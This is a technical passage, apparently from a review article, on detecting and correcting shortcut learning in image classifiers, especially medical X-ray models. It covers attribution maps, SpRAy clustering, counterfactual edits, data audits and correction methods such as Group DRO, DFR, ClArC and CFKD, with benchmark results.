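Unit A supplied 8 of the 10 points and unit B supplied 2. Three-quarters of A's input came from the tag, so the tag receives 6 of A's 8 points and the outline receives 2. B's input was +2 from the outline and −1 from the grass, which add up to 1. The outline therefore receives 2/1 · 2 = 4 of B's points and the grass receives −1/1 · 2 = −2. In total, the tag has 6 points, the outline 6 and the grass −2, which again add up to 10.

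LRP has several versions. One that Anders and colleagues describe multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ, where γ is a number the user chooses, before dividing the shares. With γ = 1, unit B's contributions count as +4 and −1, and the totals become 6 for the tag, 4.67 for the outline and −0.67 for the grass. The tag now looks more important than the outline, although the network and the picture have not changed.

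Deleting the tag lowers the score by 6, and deleting the outline instead lowers it by 4, because unit B then switches off. Neither version of the map gives the correct figure for the outline, since a map divides up the score the model produced and doesn't calculate what the score would have been for another picture.

### Maps from slopes

Other methods use the gradient, which measures how much the score would change if one pixel became very slightly brighter. A gradient map is quick to calculate, but it can miss a cue that has already had its full effect. Suppose a model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where x is the strength of a watermark. At x = 2 the output is 1. Making the watermark slightly fainter would not change the output, so the gradient is zero, even though removing the watermark would reduce the output to 0.

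**Integrated gradients** deals with this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank image to the real one. In the example, the slope is 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and 0 as x rises from 1 to 2. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the total change of 2 gives 1, the watermark's full effect. But the result depends on the starting image. If that image already had the watermark, the method would attribute no effect to the watermark.

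**Grad-CAM**, which researchers often use on medical images, works with the feature grids in a late layer of the network. Each grid records where in the image one feature is active. For each grid, the method averages the slope of the score with respect to the grid's cells and multiplies the grid by that average. It then adds the grids and sets negative totals to zero. For DenseNet-121 at its usual input size, the final grids have only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A map this coarse can highlight the upper corner of an X-ray, but it can't separate a small marker there from the shoulder beside it.

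All these methods need access to the model's internals. A developer who can only send pictures to a model and read its answers can still use **occlusion**, which means hiding one patch of the picture at a time and recording how much the output changes. This takes far more computation, because the model must run again for every patch.

### From one map to thousands

Nobody can study a separate map for each of ImageNet's million-odd photographs. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), the method that exposed the aeroplane network's use of padding, partly automates the work:

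1. Compute an attribution map for every picture that has a given label, and shrink the maps to a common size.
2. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and divide them into clusters that have many links inside and few links between them.
3. Look at some pictures and maps from each cluster, and work out what they have in common.

The user doesn't have to name a cue beforehand. If the maps for a cluster of horse pictures are all bright in the lower left corner, the user can check that corner for a cue. But a person still has to inspect the clusters, and Anders and colleagues acknowledge that the original procedure involves considerable manual work on a collection as large as ImageNet, which is why they extended it.

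SpRAy works best when a cue stays in one place. Maps of a tag that moves around the picture have little in common, so the clustering may not group them together. A cue that covers the whole picture, such as the contrast setting of an X-ray machine, may leave no distinctive pattern in the maps. If a cue appears in almost every picture with the label, its cluster may look like the normal case. The clusters also don't reliably provide the group labels that many correction methods need.

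Accidental cues are harder to find than planted ones. In a backdoor attack, someone stamps a pattern on pictures from many categories and gives them all the same false label. Apart from the pattern, these pictures don't resemble the others with that label, so a method called Spectral Signature finds them by looking for outliers in the network's internal activity. An accidental cue, such as a copyright tag on photos of horses, appears on correctly labeled pictures, which don't stand out in this way. Anders and colleagues point out that because such a cue nearly always accompanies proper evidence, it influences the model much less than a planted pattern does.

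### Editing the picture

A counterfactual test shows more directly than a map whether an answer depends on a feature. But the edit itself may change the answer, as with the retouched horse pictures. For example, the training data probably included no X-rays partly covered by a grey rectangle.

The remedy is a **control edit**, which makes the same kind of change somewhere it shouldn't matter. DeGrave and colleagues used 1,000 random patches as the control in their test of the X-ray markers. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) uses a simpler control. The researchers hid the region where a radiologist had marked the finding, and separately hid a far corner of the film. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model from Google, had answered 53 of 80 questions correctly. Hiding the marked region changed 23 of these answers, and hiding the corner changed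 4. The difference is good evidence that the model used the marked region in many of its correct answers.

LLaVA-Med-7B answered all 79 of its questions correctly, but neither edit changed any of its answers. A text-only version of MedGemma, which can't receive images, was right in 67 of 80 cases, and its answers didn't change either. LLaVA-Med-7B's perfect score can't be evidence that it relied on the finding, because it gave the same answers when the finding was removed.

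The 30 correct answers that MedGemma-1.5-4B kept are harder to interpret. The model may have inferred them from the text, or it may have used a legitimate sign outside the marked region, since some findings leave signs in more than one place. Any test that removes one thing at a time has this problem, as with the earlier detector that accepted either a horse or a tag.

**Concept activation vectors** can be used to test for a cue that someone can recognise but not easily edit. The developer collects one set of pictures with the cue and another without it, and records the network's internal activity for both. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two sets, and its weights form a direction that represents the cue. The developer measures how much the score for a category rises when the activity moves slightly in that direction. This test covers a whole collection of pictures, but the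 developer must already suspect a cue to choose the two sets. If all the pictures with a ruler also show darker skin lesions, the direction will represent both.

### Letting a second network make the edit

A generative model can propose changes that nobody has thought of. The aim is to find a picture x′ that resembles the original x but gets a different answer from the model f, which means making

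distance(x, x′) + λ · loss(f(x′), other label)

as small as possible, where λ sets the balance between the two terms. With no further restriction, the result is usually useless to a person, because faint noise spread over all the pixels can change a network's answer. Researchers therefore restrict x′ to realistic pictures, which they do by having a generative model draw it.

Another approach is to train two generators on two collections of images, such as X-rays with and without a disease. The first alters an X-ray from one collection to look as if it came from the other, and the second turns it back. Training penalises the pair if the restored X-ray differs from the original, so the generators tend to change only what distinguishes the collections. A person then compares the X-rays before and after the first alteration. DeGrave and colleagues trained such generators on their COVID-19 data,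 and the changes included the lettering on the X-rays.

These generators learn how two collections differ, whether or not the classifier uses those differences, so the developer still has to run the classifier on the altered films. If the generator has changed the lettering, the lungs and the brightness together, a change in the classifier's answer doesn't show which edit caused it. The developer can find out by making each edit separately, with its own control. A generator may also fail to reproduce a rare or very fine cue, and then the comparison won't reveal it.

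### Does the map describe the model?

If a map describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back, produced maps that hardly changed when the higher layers were random. They still showed the object's outlines, because the method tends to redraw the edges in a picture. A doctor would probably find such a map convincing, even though the network could no longer classify anything.

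Passing this test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that it marks the evidence behind an answer. Developers of vision-language models often present attention maps as explanations. These maps show how strongly a model draws on each patch of an image when it moves information around. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested more directly whether such maps mark the evidence, using chest X-rays. They hid small patches one at a time, recorded which ones changed a model's prediction, and compared the result with the model's attention map.

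The correlation between the attention an image patch received and the effect of hiding it was between −0.05 and −0.17 for three versions of MedGemma-4B, and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL. These models did use the images, but the patches that received more attention were, if anything, slightly less important to the answer. LLaVA-RAD had a positive correlation, but only because hiding patches had almost no effect on its answers, which were the same without the image 99.1% of the time.

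*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) also reports the same test on two ordinary X-ray classifiers with gradient-based maps. The correlations were 0.21 for DenseNet-121 and 0.17 for ResNet-50, so the failure of attention in vision-language models doesn't extend to every kind of map. Still, 0.21 is a weak correlation for a method that people use to explain individual diagnoses. Part of the mismatch may come from hiding patches, which gives the model unfamiliar images and can't reveal evidence that is present in two places at once.

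A bright spot on a vision transformer's relevance map may not show which part of the image the model relied on. These models cut a picture into patches and exchange information between them in every layer, so the internal activity at a background patch may hold information about the whole image. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a transformer could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while its most relevant patches lay outside the lesion. They attribute this partly to background shortcuts, but they also cite evidence that transformers store general information in patches that look irrelevant. If that happened here, the model could have used the lesion and stored the result in background patches. Hiding the background in the original image would help distinguish the two explanations.

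Someone can also deliberately make a model's maps misleading. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model can be altered to produce almost any attribution map without changing its predictions. A hospital that receives both a model and its maps from a seller should therefore not treat the maps as independent evidence.

### Maps compared with radiologists

Medical studies more often compare a map with a radiologist's outline of the finding. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside that outline. On 520 findings from Stanford Hospital, it did so 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the outline 88.8% of the time, so 100% would be too strict a standard.

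Hit rates vary widely around this average, depending on the finding. For enlarged hearts on films from the NIH, the source of the classifiers' training data, DenseNet-121 hit the outline in 96.4% of cases. But the heart is in much the same place on every film, so a map that always had a bright spot there would also do very well.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used this idea to test four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) on three public X-ray datasets and an additional group of patients with a collapsed lung. According to the Russian news report *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heat maps"), the models' heat maps were no more accurate on typical cases than simple templates built from averaged anatomy. The models often highlighted where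 a disease usually occurs instead of where it was on the X-ray being examined. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma used the image to locate the finding only in atypical cases, where it was far from its usual place.

Atypical cases can help show whether a model detects a disease or relies on where it usually appears. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients have a finding at the base of the right lung and 20 have it elsewhere. A fixed template for the right base scores 80%, but so does a model that detects the disease in 80% of patients regardless of location, so the overall score doesn't distinguish them. On the 20 atypical films, the template scores zero, while the detector still scores 80%.

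In The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, the principal investigator, Syed Faizan, suggests that the models may make the diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. Removing the diagnostic information made the maps less accurate, which fits his suggestion. A model told to consider a collapsed lung can place the map based on roughly where collapsed lungs tend to appear.

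The team also asked two radiologists to judge the maps, in a study of 124 cases. MAIRA-2's maps overlapped best with the marked regions, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers reasonably think that a broader map may be more useful to a doctor, who also has to examine the area around an abnormality. But neither ranking is much evidence of which pixels produced the answer. MedGemma-4B is one of the models in which Sadanandan and Behzadan found that attention didn't match the effect of hiding patches.

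Improving a map on one of these aims can make it worse on the other. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* introduces PACE, a method that makes maps better at locating a finding. Its maps agreed better with radiologists when a loose overlap counted as agreement, but they agreed less well with the classifier's own behaviour on all three types of network and in every training run. The paper recommends the older class activation map to anyone who wants to know why the model made its prediction.

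A map that highlights an area outside the radiologist's outline is therefore worth investigating, but the model may have used the wrong evidence or the map may misrepresent what the model used. A map inside the outline is less reassuring than it looks, because either problem could still be present.

### Can a map reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

The horse tag suggests that a map can reveal a cue nobody suspected, since the researchers didn't know the tags existed until a map highlighted the corner. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues systematically tested whether explanations would alert a user who didn't know what to look for. They added artificial cues to training pictures, so that they knew which models relied on them, and tried attribution maps, concept tests and a method that ranks the training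 examples that most influenced an answer. None of the three was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did worst with cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution maps sometimes also highlighted a cue in models that didn't rely on it.

These results don't contradict the horse study. The tag was small, legible, in a fixed place and far from the animal, which made it about the easiest kind of cue to find with a map. The plain sky in the aeroplane padding was much harder to spot by eye.

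*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a cue of the easy kind. An attention head is one of many parallel parts of a transformer that determine which image patches to draw information from. In one chest X-ray, a head placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, 68 times what an even spread would give it. The patch contained the annotation "D CLINO", and the lungs received almost no attention. The head gave a corner more attention than the lungs in 123 of 200 films, typically when the corner had high local contrast, as lettering does.

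That example is extreme. Across the 123 films, the corner patches received on average only about three times an even share of attention. A model also has many attention heads, so one that attends to lettering may not affect the diagnosis. A developer could test whether it does, for example by covering the annotation in one copy of each film and an equally large piece of empty corner in another.

### Comparing the maps of three models

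People can't recognise some cues by looking at a map, however good it is. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors generally can't say which features reveal it. If a model used those features to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, its maps might look ordinary.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares maps instead of relying on a person to interpret them. It uses three models. The first is the model under investigation. The second learns to make the same diagnosis from data in which the disease is about equally common in men and women, so knowing a patient's sex doesn't help. The third learns to predict sex.

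For each model, OSCAR computes attribution maps for a set of test images, divides every image into the same regions and ranks the regions by importance. It then takes each region's median rank across all the images to produce one list per model. If the suspect model relies on sex, its list should resemble the sex predictor's more than one would expect from the balanced model's list.

One way to measure this is a partial correlation, which removes what both lists share with a third. Call the suspect model T, the sex predictor S and the balanced model B, and let r be the ordinary correlation between two lists. The partial correlation is

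(r(T,S) − r(T,B) · r(S,B)) / √((1 − r(T,B)²) · (1 − r(S,B)²)).

With made-up correlations of 0.6 between T and S, 0.7 between T and B, and 0.5 between S and B, this is (0.6 − 0.35)/0.62, or about 0.40. The suspect model and the sex predictor still tend to rely on the same regions after allowing for those that matter to the diagnosis. If r(T,S) had been 0.35, the result would have been zero, and the diagnosis would have explained all of the resemblance. OSCAR then tests whether the correlation could be due to chance and maps the regions that contribute most to it.

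Achara and colleagues tried the method on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. In each case, the suspected shortcut was sex or gender. The correlations were stable across training runs and reflected how strongly the label and the attribute went together in the training data.

They describe the result as correlational evidence, and two models may indeed use the same region for different reasons. Fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom of the chest, where breast tissue also shows on the film, so a disease model and a sex predictor would both rank that region highly. The balanced model is meant to correct for this overlap, but it may have its own shortcuts. OSCAR works without anyone marking where the cue is, but it requires a record of each patient's sex and someone to think of sex as a possible problem.

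### Auditing the data instead of the model

A network can learn a shortcut only if a cue correlates with the label and the network can detect that cue. One can check both conditions in the data before training a diagnostic model. G-AUDIT, a method that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, does this for every recorded property of the data, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the type of camera. It scores each property on utility, which is how much information the property gives about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can recover the property from the image or record. The researchers applied it to photographs of skin lesions, clinical notes and data from intensive care.

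A property is a risk when both its utility and its detectability are high. The hospital's telephone number might predict the diagnosis perfectly, but it does no harm if it leaves no trace in the image. In Bender and colleagues' experiment with two photoacoustic scanners, the scanner used for an image was perfectly detectable but had no utility as long as scanner and disease were unrelated.

Utility is often measured by mutual information, which is 0 bits when a property gives no information about a yes-or-no label and 1 bit when it fully determines an evenly split one. If 75% of the people on one scanner are ill and 25% on the other, the scanner has a utility of 0.19 bits. Bender and colleagues could already see a bias at about 62% and 38%, where the utility is only 0.05 bits. A low utility score is therefore no reason to ignore a property that networks can detect easily.

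A data audit can examine dozens of properties without anyone having to suspect a particular one, and it can prompt a developer to collect better data while that is still possible. But it covers only properties that someone recorded, and PASCAL VOC's annotations, for example, did not include copyright tags. An audit also can't show whether a particular model relies on a property, only that the data would allow it to.

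### Which methods raise a suspicion, and which confirm one?

SpRAy and generative models are the best ways to find unsuspected cues that a trained model may rely on, because neither requires the user to name a cue in advance. A single attribution map can also reveal such a cue if it is visible and somewhere it obviously doesn't belong, and sparse autoencoders may turn up an unexpected feature inside the network. A data audit can find suspect cues before training, but only among recorded properties. All of these methods produce false leads, so none is enough to show that a model relied on a particular cue.

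Confirming that a model relies on a suspected cue requires editing that cue, making a control edit, and testing enough pictures to show how often the answer changes. Concept tests and OSCAR also require a named cue, but they measure an association inside the model or between models and don't show directly that the cue changes a diagnosis.

Some cues can't be edited cleanly. For example, nobody can turn a man's chest X-ray into a woman's and be sure that nothing else has changed. In such cases, a developer can choose different patients instead of editing the images, as Bender and colleagues did for their test sets. If performance falls steadily as the link between the cue and the disease weakens and then reverses across the test sets, the model relies on the cue or on something closely correlated with it.

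## Can the reliance be removed?

A developer who has confirmed that a model relies on a cue can retrain the model with a different objective, alter its internal activity, or train it on examples in which the cue no longer accompanies the label. Most of these repairs require someone to identify the cue and the training images that contain it.

### Giving small groups more weight

Ordinary training pushes down the average loss, to which small groups contribute little. **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimisation) pushes down the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It looks for the weights that minimise

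max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(network(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the sum covers the n_g examples in group g. In the earlier example with 1,000 pictures, this objective favours the honest detector over the tag rule, despite the tag rule's higher average accuracy.

Training on only the worst group at each step is unstable. The usual version therefore trains on all the groups at once and gives each a weight that grows while its loss stays high. A large network can still memorise the small groups and keep relying on the wrong feature. To prevent this, developers penalise large parameters strongly and stop training early. They also need a group label for every training image.

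**Deep feature reweighting** (DFR) requires less computation. The developer freezes all but the last layer of the trained network and refits that layer on a small set with equally many examples from each group. This assumes that the earlier layers have already learned to detect both the horse and the tag, and that the last layer just gives the tag too much weight. The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set, so if the smallest of four groups has eight examples, the set can have at most 32. The paper that introduced DFR recommends using images that the network has not trained on.

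### Blocking the cue inside the network

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) uses the concept activation vectors described earlier. The developer takes images with the same label, say horses, and subtracts the average internal activity for those without a tag from the average for those with one. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that represents the tag. The images need to share a label because most tagged images show horses, so comparing all tagged images with all untagged ones would make v partly represent horses.

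The projective version, P-ClArC, replaces the activity a of every image by

a − ((a − z) · v) v,

where z is the average activity for images without the cue. Suppose a layer has two units, one for the horse and one for the tag. A tagged horse produces a = (3, 5), and untagged horses average z = (2, 1). If v is (0, 1), the result is (3, 1), so the tag's signal falls to its normal level and the horse's signal stays the same. If a poor estimate gives v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is about (0.7, 2.0). The correction has then removed most of the evidence for the horse and left some of the tag. Even a good estimate may not be enough. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that projecting out a direction can leave the cue in a non-linear form that later layers can still read.

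P-ClArC applies the same projection to every category, although text, for example, is proper evidence for "book jacket" and not for "broom". Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) can be limited to chosen categories. It leaves the activity alone and retrains the network with an added penalty,

loss + λ · (slope of the output along v)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Related methods penalise attributions to regions of each image that someone has marked as irrelevant to the task. This suits a marker in the corner of an X-ray, but not a colour cast that covers a whole tissue slide. The penalty also trains the network to produce a clean attribution map, which, as the previous section showed, isn't always an accurate account of what the network used.

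### Adding counterexamples

**Counterfactual knowledge distillation** (CFKD) changes the training data. For a network that is supposed to recognise smiles but relies on a watermark, it works as follows:

1. A generative model alters a picture of an unsmiling person just enough for the network to answer "smiling".
2. An expert looks at the result. If the person now smiles, the network reacted to the right feature, and the picture is of no further use.
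3. If the face is unchanged and only the watermark has become bolder, the picture joins the training data with the label "not smiling".
4. The developer retrains the network on the enlarged collection and can repeat the procedure.

The new pictures mostly belong to the small groups, where the cue and the label disagree. Nobody has to name the cue in advance or label any groups, and the method can work even when a group is empty, a case Group DRO and DFR can't handle. But the generative model has to be able to draw the cue, and the expert has to judge the altered pictures correctly.

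Another method, Just Train Twice, first trains a weaker network, then gives more weight in a second round to the examples it got wrong, on the assumption that they come from the small groups. It still needs some group labels to choose its settings. Every method needs some outside information. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that two different worlds can produce the same training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. The pictures of stars and moons from the first section are a simple case, since nothing in them shows whether the labels refer to shape or position.

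### Eight examples in each small group

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods under conditions that are common in medicine, with few images and a strong cue. They used five collections:

- Squares: artificial images of a small red square, which the network has to classify as dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with a watermark whose boldness goes with smiling.
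- Blond: photographs of celebrities with blond or other hair. The cue is gender.
- Camelyon17: tissue slides with and without breast cancer metastases. The cue is the colour cast of the hospital that made the slide.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth. The cue is size, which goes with the stage but doesn't define it.

For the first four, they made two versions with 1,000 images each, using 800 for training and 200 for validation, which means choosing between candidate models. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of the images, so each of the two minority groups had eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images with one label and almost none with the other, which left one minority group of the same size. They used all 1,507 follicle images unchanged.

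Before correction, the network trained on symmetric Squares classified every training image correctly, including the minority images, which it had memorised. It scored 97.5% on the validation images, 51.1% on a test set with groups of equal size, and 1.8% on the worst group in that test set. The network trained on symmetric Camelyon17 scored 99.0% on its validation images and 55.3% on its balanced test set.

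The table shows the test results after correction with the true group labels. Each cell gives the average of the four groups' accuracies, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Data | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
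| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
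| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

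Averaged over the nine rows, the first figure in each cell rises from 65% without correction to 69% with DFR, 71% with Group DRO, 75% with P-ClArC, 79% with RR-ClArC and 84% with CFKD. These methods can therefore reduce the reliance a good deal, even with eight counterexamples per group, but they rarely removed it. After the best correction for each row, the worst group was still below 71% in six of the nine rows.

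CFKD ranked well for reasons that might not hold elsewhere. The "expert" was a second network that the researchers had trained on a balanced version of the data. The other methods lacked this information, and a developer with such data could simply train on it. Sidney Bender is also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers, to give every method the same data, refitted the last layer on images that the network had already trained on. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and refitting changed little. Group DRO probably had the same problem, because they applied it to a finished network instead of training one from the start. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network still made mistakes on them, DFR performed nearly as well as CFKD.

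The tissue slides are the most realistic test of a hospital cue, and the two strongest methods failed on the asymmetric version. CFKD left the average at 75.4% and lowered the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%. RR-ClArC improved the worst group but not the average. CFKD's altered slides looked plausible to the researchers. Some showed changed cells, while others showed mainly a changed colour. The researchers had no training in pathology and couldn't tell what was wrong with the slides. A hospital could ask a pathologist, but even a pathologist may be unsure how to label a computer-generated slide.

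### Finding the groups automatically

Four of the five methods need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares, but gave no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 images in a group whose true size was ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there.

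Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern. It grouped the tissue slides by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, and the Blond images by background colour. These may also have been accidental cues, so finding them would be useful in an audit, but it didn't provide the labels that the correction needed. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to outline the clusters by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for, and someone who didn't might well have stopped at the black bar.

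Poor labels could make a correction harmful. On Follicles, RR-ClArC lowered the average from 72.5% to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, but raised it to 79.8% with the true labels. On symmetric Squares, it did better with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true ones (79.6%), although the two sets were nearly identical. A difference that large suggests that chance played a large part in the results.

### Choosing a model with two examples

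Much of that chance came from validation. Most of the methods have settings, such as which layer to block the cue in. The researchers tried many combinations and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. With two images in a minority group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One mistake in that group lowers the average over four groups by 12.5 points, while one mistake in a majority group of 98 images lowers it by about a quarter of a point.

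Suppose a validation set has only two images from a minority group, and a developer tries 20 versions of a model that each classify half of that group correctly. Each version has a 25% chance of getting both images right, so about five of them will look perfect on the group. A better version that is right 80% of the time has a 36% chance of missing at least one image and ranking below them. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to within about ten points either way takes roughly 60 images from the group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the validation set needs about 6,000 images.

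In several cases in the study, the version that looked best in validation was not the best on the test images. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, blocking the cue in the first layer looked best in validation, but blocking it in the sixth worked best on the test images. On Follicles, P-ClArC reached 76.6%, but would have reached 81.1% with a way of estimating the direction that had ranked lower in validation. When RR-ClArC used SpRAy's labels on symmetric Smiling, one of its 20 top candidates would have done about as well as the best model with true labels, but the researchers chose a much worse one because of wrongly labelled validation images. Methods with few settings, such as Group DRO, gave steadier results, probably because there were fewer chances to pick a version that had done well in validation by luck.

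### Simpler repairs with more data

A much simpler repair can be enough when there are more counterexamples. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks on two tasks. One was detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. The other was detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial noise pattern as the cue. In both tasks, the cue agreed with the label in 95% of the training images.

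They compared ordinary training with rebalancing, which shows the network the rare combinations more often until all four groups count equally. Here each rare image has to appear about 19 times as often as a common one. They also tested feature **disentanglement**, in which the network reduces each image to four numbers, then predicts the disease from two of them and the cue from the other two. Training penalises statistical dependence between the two pairs, which can be measured by distance correlation or mutual information, so that the disease pair should carry no information about the cue. Adversarial training is a related method in which a second classifier is trained to recover the cue from the network's internal numbers, and the network is trained to make it fail.

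The table gives the AUC on test sets where the researchers had reversed the link between cue and disease.

| Method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did practically as well as the best methods and took two minutes to train, compared with 52 for mutual information. On the eye scans, it was less accurate than the best methods and varied more between runs. Rebalancing alone also left more of the cue in the network. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the X-ray network's disease numbers with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, compared with 85% after ordinary training, 54% after rebalancing with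 distance correlation, and 50% by guessing. A network that retains the cue may still ignore it, but a developer who later retrains the last layer could bring the reliance back.

Müller and Berens drew on a collection of about 100,000 X-rays, so their rare groups must have been far larger than eight. A network learns what the images of a rare combination have in common when many different ones are repeated, but it mostly memorises them when the same eight are repeated. All the methods in this benchmark also need a label for the cue on every training image, and the researchers tested only cues they had chosen themselves.

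Delzer and Bender report, however, that independent benchmarks have often had mixed results, with ordinary training matching or beating the special methods in some of them. One reason may be that those benchmarks contained weaker cues. When Müller and Berens varied the strength of the cue, correction helped little on the eye scans until the cue agreed with the label about 90% of the time, although some methods helped on the X-rays at 70–85%. Research groups also make different assumptions about what a developer knows, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that they rarely compare their methods with similar ones.

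### Letting a language model name the cue

Fel and colleagues tried to remove the reliance without needing a person to name the shortcut. Their task was to detect a collapsed lung, for which a chest drain is a known shortcut. They trained on 1,152 X-rays, half showing a collapsed lung with a drain and half showing neither. Group DRO, DFR and rebalancing need images that break the link between the two, and this set had none.

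The researchers took a network already trained on X-rays, left it unchanged, and fitted only a final weighted sum. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the network's internal activity into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 then described what each feature responded to and scored how likely that was to be something other than evidence of a collapsed lung. It gave 38 of the 120 features a score of at least 8 out of 10. These included drains, but also heart monitor leads, text printed on the film and the edge of the image.

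The researchers used these features to estimate up to eight directions in the network's activity, then penalised reliance on them, much as RR-ClArC does with one direction. The final layer was right on 33.3% of the worst group after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data instead. Several versions of the penalty matched or slightly exceeded that second figure when they used the language model's directions.

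The researchers still used drain labels to balance the 600 images from which they estimated the directions, and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy. The test groups had only 25 patients each, so a single patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The worst-group accuracy of 56% is also poor for a yes-or-no question, where guessing would get about 50%. Removing the reliance on drains doesn't teach a model to recognise a collapsed lung, and no correction can use evidence that the underlying network never learned to detect.

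### Does another cue take its place?

Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that correcting one shortcut can increase a model's errors on another. They called this the Whac-a-Mole effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* explains how this can happen in a simple linear model, where each feature adds to the score if it agrees with the label and subtracts from it if it disagrees.

Suppose a bird's appearance is worth 2 points, the background 1.5 and a watermark 2.5. For a picture in which only the watermark is misleading, the score is 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, so the model is right. If a correction removes the influence of the background, the score falls to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong, because the background no longer offsets the watermark, whose weight is unchanged. The score in the worst case, where both cues mislead, improves from −2 to −0.5. In this linear model, correcting one more cue never lowers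 worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups.

The order of the corrections also matters. If the developer removes the watermark first, the worst case becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model is right on every group even though it still uses the background. The developer therefore only needs to remove the strongest cues until the proper evidence outweighs the rest. The paper reports the same pattern in deep networks on artificial and real images.

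The remaining cues also determine how many mistakes an expert can make. Suppose some edited pictures have really changed the bird but keep the old label. If the proper evidence agrees with the label in a share p of the examples, and one uncorrected cue agrees in a share r, the model tolerates such mistakes in up to

(p − r)/(2p − 1)

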